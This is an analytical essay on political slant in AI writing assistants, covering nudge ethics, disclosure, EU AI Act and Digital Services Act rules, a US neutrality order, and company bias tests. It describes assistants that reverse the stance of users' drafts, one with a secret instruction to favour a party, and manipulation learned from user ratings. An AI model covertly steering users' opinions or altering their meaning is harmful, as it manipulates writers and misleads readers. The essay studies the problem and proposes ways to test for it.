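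An assistant can be faithful to a draft without agreeing with it. A good human editor keeps the author's argument and queries the facts in the margin. But if the author insists on keeping a mistake, improvements by an editor or an assistant make the mistake more convincing. The harm to readers is a reason for the assistant to raise serious errors clearly before it polishes the text.

### Whether the designer could defend it in public

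Thaler and Sunstein later proposed a publicity test, based on the work of the political philosopher John Rawls, under which policymakers should use only nudges that they would be able and willing to defend openly. A secret instruction to favour one political party would normally fail this test, but a trade union could openly defend an assistant that helps its members argue for higher wages.

But as Barton and Grüne-Yanoff point out, the test is hypothetical. The union only has to be able to defend the slant, so it would pass even if it never told its members. *Nudge and the manipulation of choice* also argues that meeting this standard doesn't necessarily make a nudge acceptable. The test is even less useful for a slant that nobody has measured, because the company doesn't know there is anything to defend.

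Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, thinks public knowledge of a policy is not enough, and that a watchful person should be able, in principle, to unmask every nudge made under it. This protects people who never agreed to the policy. Suppose a government announces that it will fight obesity by splicing pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, too briefly for viewers to notice. Everyone knows about the policy, but nobody can tell when it is affecting them. In a cafeteria, a watchful customer can see that the fruit comes first.

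A slanted assistant lies somewhere between the cafeteria and the hidden pictures. The writer can see every suggestion, but the slant consists in how often each side appears. Suppose an assistant favours one side in 60% of its suggestions. To have an 80% chance of telling this apart from an even split, at the usual 5% significance level, a writer would need to see roughly

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.49) / 0.1)² ≈ 194

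independent suggestions on the same subject. Nobody sees that many while writing a letter. Designers could make the slant easier to spot with a button that shows what the assistant would have suggested to somebody on the other side. A writer could then check for a slant on the spot, without keeping count.

### Whether users would approve

When a planner can't measure what is good for people, Thaler and Sunstein suggest choosing the arrangement that the fewest people opt out of. This test would be a poor guide for writing assistants. Writers in the main experiment by Röttger and colleagues rarely edited the assistant's paragraphs, even though most disliked the idea of seeming more politically extreme. Satisfaction ratings would also be a poor guide if people rate an assistant higher when it agrees with them.

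A better test would ask people whether they approve once they understand what the assistant does. If they are asked after the assistant has persuaded them, they will probably be happy with the result. Asking beforehand avoids this, but many people have no settled view to consult. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, criticises Thaler and Sunstein for judging nudges by people's "purified" preferences, roughly what they would want if they were well informed and thinking clearly. He objects that behavioural economics itself finds that people don't have a stable ranking of the alternatives. Someone who has never thought about the minimum wage may likewise have no true opinion of it for an assistant to respect.

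However, people can have firmer views about the process. Somebody with no opinion on wages may still be sure they don't want software to choose one for them. Companies could therefore ask users before they start which kinds of influence they would accept.

Bovens also suggests checking whether a new preference fits with the rest of what a person wants and whether it survives when the nudge is gone. He compares people who fail these checks to the fox in the fable, who turns against grapes he can't reach but would soon eat them again if somebody lowered the vine. An opinion that disappears when the assistant is off was hardly the writer's own. But Bovens recognises that a lasting change isn't automatically better, since some people will worry even more about nudges that permanently alter what they want.

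### Easy refusal and active choice

Defenders of nudges often say that anyone who dislikes them can easily refuse. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff say this requires people to know that someone is nudging them and to have enough attention and self-control to resist. Even then, resisting takes some effort.

Writers can refuse an inline suggestion without pressing a key, but only after reading it, and reading alone may be enough to shift an opinion. To avoid that influence, they would have to switch suggestions off before any appeared. An off switch buried in a settings menu therefore offers little protection to writers who don't know the suggestions are slanted.

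The remaining option is to make people choose. Hausman and Welch look favourably on this because it counteracts inertia without pushing anyone towards a particular option. Asking before every political sentence would be annoying, but an assistant could ask once, during set-up, whether the user wants no suggestions on political subjects, suggestions only after they have taken a side, or arguments from both sides. The order and wording of the options would also have some influence, though probably less than an undisclosed slant.

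These settings don't require the company to know anyone's politics. To mirror each user's opinions across all their writing, an assistant would need a political profile of that user. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff describe a similar problem with personalised nudges, which may be impossible to design for people who don't want anyone to collect information about their preferences.

Many people will click through the set-up screen without reading it, so the company still needs a default. For inline suggestions on contested subjects, the easiest default to justify is to suggest nothing until the writer has taken a side, because at worst the writer has to compose a sentence unaided. For rewrites, the best default is to keep the writer's stance and put any doubts about the facts in a separate comment. A user who wants a more forceful post can ask for one.

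### Whether companies owe users disclosure

In most trials, telling people about a default or a slant did little to weaken its effect, so protection alone is a weak reason for companies to disclose one. The stronger reason is that people have a claim to know who is influencing them and how. Hausman and Welch say that a government should treat its citizens as agents who direct their own lives, and so should be reluctant to influence them except by rational persuasion. A software company has different duties from a government, but its users also rely on it while they work out what to say. If the company knows about a slant and doesn't tell them, it is treating their opinions as something to manage.

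Disclosure is also useful in ways that the experiments didn't measure. A writer who learns that an assistant favours one side may be just as susceptible to its next suggestion, but can still switch the assistant off, try a competitor, ask a friend to read the draft or complain. Similarly, we expect a doctor to disclose shares in the company that makes a drug, even if nearly every patient takes the drug anyway.

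Disclosure may mainly benefit whoever makes it. In the experiment by Steffel and colleagues, the landlord seemed more ethical for disclosing his defaults. A company could likewise use a notice to look honest while keeping a slant that it ought to remove. Companies therefore owe users both disclosure and a defensible default, and disclosure can't excuse an indefensible one.

The content of the notice also matters. *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation* calls a nudge transparent if the people it affects can work out who designed it, what it is for and how it works. "AI can make mistakes" gives them none of this information. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would break down a system's leanings by type, name likely sources such as the training data, and come in different versions for different countries. It would also need to list issues separately,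 since an assistant's leanings can differ between them.

Publishing this information also matters to people who never use the assistant, since they read what others write with it. Schmidt (2017) argues in *The Power to Nudge* that nudging needn't put citizens under somebody else's control if it is suitably transparent and democratically controlled. Disclosure by a private company provides only the transparency, but voters and legislators need to know about a slant before they can control it.

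A useful notice for the café worker might say that, in the company's tests, the assistant turned 9% of posts against a higher minimum wage into posts in favour, and 1% of posts in favour into posts against. A company that has never run such a test can't write that notice, so a duty to disclose a slant has to include a duty to test for one.

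## What law and company practice require

No EU rule clearly requires a company to test whether its writing assistant favours one side of an issue, but several come close. Most of them are in the AI Act, a 2024 law that takes effect in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed some of the dates. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Who has to comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
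| Ban on harmful manipulation (AI Act, Article 5(1)(a)) | Companies that supply an AI system, and organisations and professionals that use it | 2 February 2025 |
| Machine-readable mark on AI output (Article 50(2)) | Companies that supply the system | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Visible label on some published text (Article 50(4)) | Organisations and professionals that use the system | 2 August 2026 |
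| Duties for "high-risk" systems, including those meant to influence elections | Mainly companies that supply the system | 2 December 2027 |
| Risk assessments (Digital Services Act, Article 34) | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users | Already applies |

### The ban on manipulative techniques

The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions. A system is illegal only if it meets all of them:

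1. Somebody places the system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The distorted behaviour causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

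The assistant from the earlier example, which has a secret instruction to favour one party when people write to their local newspaper, meets the first condition because it is on the market.

Its technique may well qualify too, because the European Commission's guidelines list "misdirection" among their examples of subliminal techniques. Misdirection means drawing attention to some content so that people don't notice other content, which fairly describes an assistant that keeps offering one side's arguments while the writer is trying to think. Most of the guidelines' examples fit less well, because they are things like images flashed too briefly to notice, and a writer can read every suggestion. Telling users about the slant would not necessarily make it legal, because the ban extends to techniques that people notice but cannot resist.

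This part of the ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The guidelines give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rate its responses higher when it uses them. If the manipulation is "merely incidental", however, this part of the ban does not apply, provided the company has taken precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. It might therefore cover a program that keeps whichever suggestions users accept most often, but probably not a slant learned from web pages.

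The condition about distorted behaviour is harder to apply. The guidelines exclude minor influence but mention people's ability to form opinions and beliefs. In the 2023 experiment on social media, the favourable assistant changed the survey answers of at least one person in ten. A regulator could reasonably call that effect minor for any one writer but substantial for the group, and the ban covers both. But a survey answer is hardly a decision in the way a vote is, and these experiments measured attitudes, not votes.

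The requirement of significant harm is the biggest obstacle to applying the Article 5 ban. *Recital 29* of the Act's preamble lists harms to physical health, psychological health and financial interests. The words "in particular" leave room for others, but a changed opinion about the death penalty doesn't resemble any of the three. The guidelines also call for a narrow reading, because this ban carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Even the assistant with the secret instruction is therefore probably legal under Article 5, unless a regulator accepts damage to an election as significant harm. An assistant that steered people towards its owner's loans would be more likely to break the ban, because it could harm their financial interests.

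No early case settled these points. A year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement of Article 5.

### When AI text needs a mark

Article 50(2) requires companies to mark AI-generated or AI-altered text in a way that software can read, and to provide a way to detect it. The requirement also covers text that mixes human and AI writing. It exempts "standard editing" and output that doesn't substantially alter what the user supplied or its meaning.

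The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt grammar correction, minor polishing and translation from marking. Summaries need a mark, as does rewriting that changes "style, structure and meaning" beyond minor corrections. Elsewhere, the guidelines describe editing as more than standard if it materially affects the "meaning, style or intent" of a text. Because the first wording uses "and" while the second uses "or", a rewrite that keeps every claim but makes a hesitant writer sound certain clearly needs a mark under the second and arguably not under the first.

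The guidelines assume that one can tell a harmless correction from a change of meaning. The evidence on ordinary assistants shows how difficult that is. When a student's essay on self-driving cars went through a grammar edit, the model reversed part of the reasoning. The request was for standard editing, but the result was not. Where a system does both kinds of work, the European Commission exempts only the output with minor changes, so a company has three choices:

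- It can mark everything, including corrected commas, which would make the mark nearly meaningless.
- It can exempt the whole grammar feature, in which case the reversed essay goes out unmarked.
- It can compare the meaning of each draft with the meaning of its edit, and mark the text if they differ.

Only the last option follows the guidelines closely. It would also give the company most of what it needs to warn the writer, and a warning would be more useful than the mark. According to a news report that Tsirtsis and colleagues cite, LinkedIn dropped its feature for improving posts and launched a proofreader. That change brings LinkedIn closer to being exempt, whether or not the law was the reason.

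It is also unclear whether inline suggestions need a mark. The guidelines exempt very short outputs, such as single words, so finishing a word needs no mark. The suggestions of about 24 words in the experiment on standardised testing look too long for this exemption, but the guidelines give no limit. The law requires only what is technically feasible, and marking text that short may not be, because a text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words that takes a fair amount of text to detect.

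### When readers have to see a label

A machine-readable mark is invisible unless somebody checks for it. Article 50(4) requires a visible label, but only on text that an organisation or professional publishes to inform the public about matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes are exempt. Text is also exempt if it has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it.

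| Text | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|
| A tenant's letter with the spelling corrected | No | No |
| The same letter rewritten to be much milder | Yes | No, because it is private correspondence |
| A café worker's post on wages, rewritten to be more forceful | Yes | No, because the use is personal |
| A newspaper column rewritten with AI, which an editor then checks | Yes | No, because of the editorial exception |
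| AI-written articles on EU policy that nobody checks | Yes | Yes |

The editorial exception applies only if reviewers know the subject and examine the substance of the text. The European Commission treats checking the facts as the minimum, so a quick look at the grammar isn't enough. The exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has approved the text.

But this kind of review protects readers from errors, not slant. An editor can confirm that each argument in a column is true without noticing that the assistant supplied four for one side and one for the other. An editor who never saw the columnist's draft also wouldn't know that the assistant had made the view more extreme. The columnist could notice both, but writers rarely edit an assistant's draft.

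A label would not fill this gap, because readers would learn from it that AI was involved but not which way the AI shifted the opinion in the text. Labels also did little to reduce persuasion in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. The better argument for marks is that they would help researchers look for drift in published text.

A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. National authorities handle most enforcement, but the EU's AI Office is responsible when one company makes both the model and the product, or when the assistant is part of a very large platform.

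### The Digital Services Act

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and assess "systemic risks", including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. They must also take reasonable measures against those risks, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

The platform rules on risk assessment cover an assistant built into LinkedIn or X, but not one in an email program or word processor, because they apply to services that spread users' content to the public. An assistant in a word processor could therefore slant a post without anyone having to assess the risk, even if the writer then pasted the post into LinkedIn. LinkedIn would have to consider the effects of AI-written posts in general, but it could not see the earlier draft.

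### Whether the rules leave a gap

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that biased editing is a problem the law doesn't reach. They go through the rules one by one:

- Companies that make general-purpose models must document how they tested them, but it is unclear whether they have to test for slanted editing.
- Makers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also assess systemic risks. The researchers doubt that a bias in users' posts would count, because the Act's examples concern illegal, false or discriminatory content.
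- The high-risk category covers systems "intended" to influence elections or voting, which a button for improving posts is not.
- Platforms have to assess risks to civic discourse, but judges might not accept biased edits as such a risk without proof that they change opinions or votes.

In the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, senior author Sandra Wachter says the law "has yet to catch up with" this form of influence.

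The point about elections may be even stronger than they suggest. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documents. An operator who secretly favours a party would presumably leave that out of all three. A regulator could try to prove the real purpose from internal records, but would first need a reason to look for them. The duties for this category also don't apply until December 2027.

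They seem to concede too much on the Digital Services Act, though. They write that biased outputs don't appear to reach the threshold of disinformation, which has to be false or misleading. But the duty to assess risks concerns negative effects on civic discourse, which the European Commission describes as "including through disinformation", so false content is only one possible cause. The duty covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones. A platform can't wait for proof of harm before doing the assessment, because the assessment is meant to look for it. After the experiments on writers' attitudes and the audit of Grok, X would struggle to argue that such effects are unforeseeable.

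Their analysis also leaves out two other laws that might apply. The ban in Article 5 covers unintended manipulation, although its harm condition makes it a weak tool. Consumer law prohibits companies from misleading people about a product's main characteristics. If a company advertises that its assistant improves posts while keeping their meaning, but its own tests show that the assistant often reverses that meaning, the claim looks misleading. According to the European Commission, the EU's highest court has held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. That decision must be commercial, such as whether to subscribe, so consumer law would protect customers but not the people who read their posts.

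One could also defend leaving this gap in the law. If the law penalised slant, officials would have to decide what a neutral post about abortion looks like, and a government could use that power against assistants whose politics it disliked. This is a serious objection to requiring neutrality, but a much weaker one to requiring companies to run tests with mirrored posts.

The gap looks real for assistants in email programs and word processors. For those built into large platforms, it looks narrower than Tsirtsis and colleagues claim, because the platforms have a duty under the Digital Services Act that a regulator could enforce. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt, with some reason, that the EU will enforce it against American companies, although the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking other parts of the Act.

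### Neutrality rules in the United States

The American federal government has a rule on slant only for the models it buys. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and show "ideological neutrality". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Although the order requires neutrality, it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma and offers no example from the right.

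Of the four versions of the newspaper assistant, the order prohibits the one with the secret instruction and permits the one with the disclosed slant. It also permits a slant that nobody knows about, because that slant isn't intentional. A company that has measured a slant and left it alone could argue that it never built the slant in on purpose. The order therefore applies only to intentional slant, but the evidence suggests that much of the slant in ordinary assistants can arise without anyone intending it.

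Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 put the order into practice mainly by telling agencies to ask suppliers for documents, such as a summary of the model and its acceptable uses, and for a way to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies that want more detail can ask for bias test results. That could lead companies to run such tests, but people outside government benefit only if the company publishes the results or sells everyone the same model.

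State law adds little on this point. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, requires large providers to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio, but not in text.

### How companies test for political slant

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's, from October, used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with versions of each question ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating political opinions as the assistant's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any political bias, but most of what people ask ChatGPT has nothing to do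 with politics, so the rate among political answers would be higher.

Anthropic's November test used 1,350 pairs of mirrored requests on 150 topics, such as one for an essay in favour of a policy and one for an essay against it. One of Anthropic's own models graded whether both requests got equally good help, whether the answers acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Newer models have since replaced all four.

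| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to political questions | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasive text written from scratch | No | Yes |
| Edits of a user's own draft | No | No |
| Inline suggestions | No | No |

The missing rows matter because, as Tsirtsis and colleagues found, a model's stated opinions are a poor predictor of its edits. A model could do well on both companies' tests and still turn posts against a policy into posts for it. Mirrored essay requests wouldn't reveal this because each request specifies which side to take, while the difficulty in editing is working out the user's side and keeping to it.

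The companies also publish some of their rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a document on how its models should behave, says they should take an objective point of view by default and not pursue an agenda of their own. Anthropic publishes the standing instructions for its Claude apps, and X has published those for Grok's explanations. Outsiders can check these documents for a guideline like the one that slanted Grok. But the documents describe how a company wants its models to behave, while a user deciding whether to trust a rewrite needs to know how often rewrites go wrong and in which direction.

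Measuring that would be cheap. Suppose an assistant reverses 9% of posts against a higher minimum wage and 1% of posts in favour, as in the notice imagined for the café worker. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 × 0.91 + 0.01 × 0.99) / 0.08² ≈ 112

posts on each side. Covering 100 issues would take about 22,400 edits, which a company could run and grade automatically, with people checking a sample of the reversals. Inline suggestions would need a separate test that stops drafts at points where the writer has not yet taken a side, as after "In my view,", and counts which side the assistant picks.
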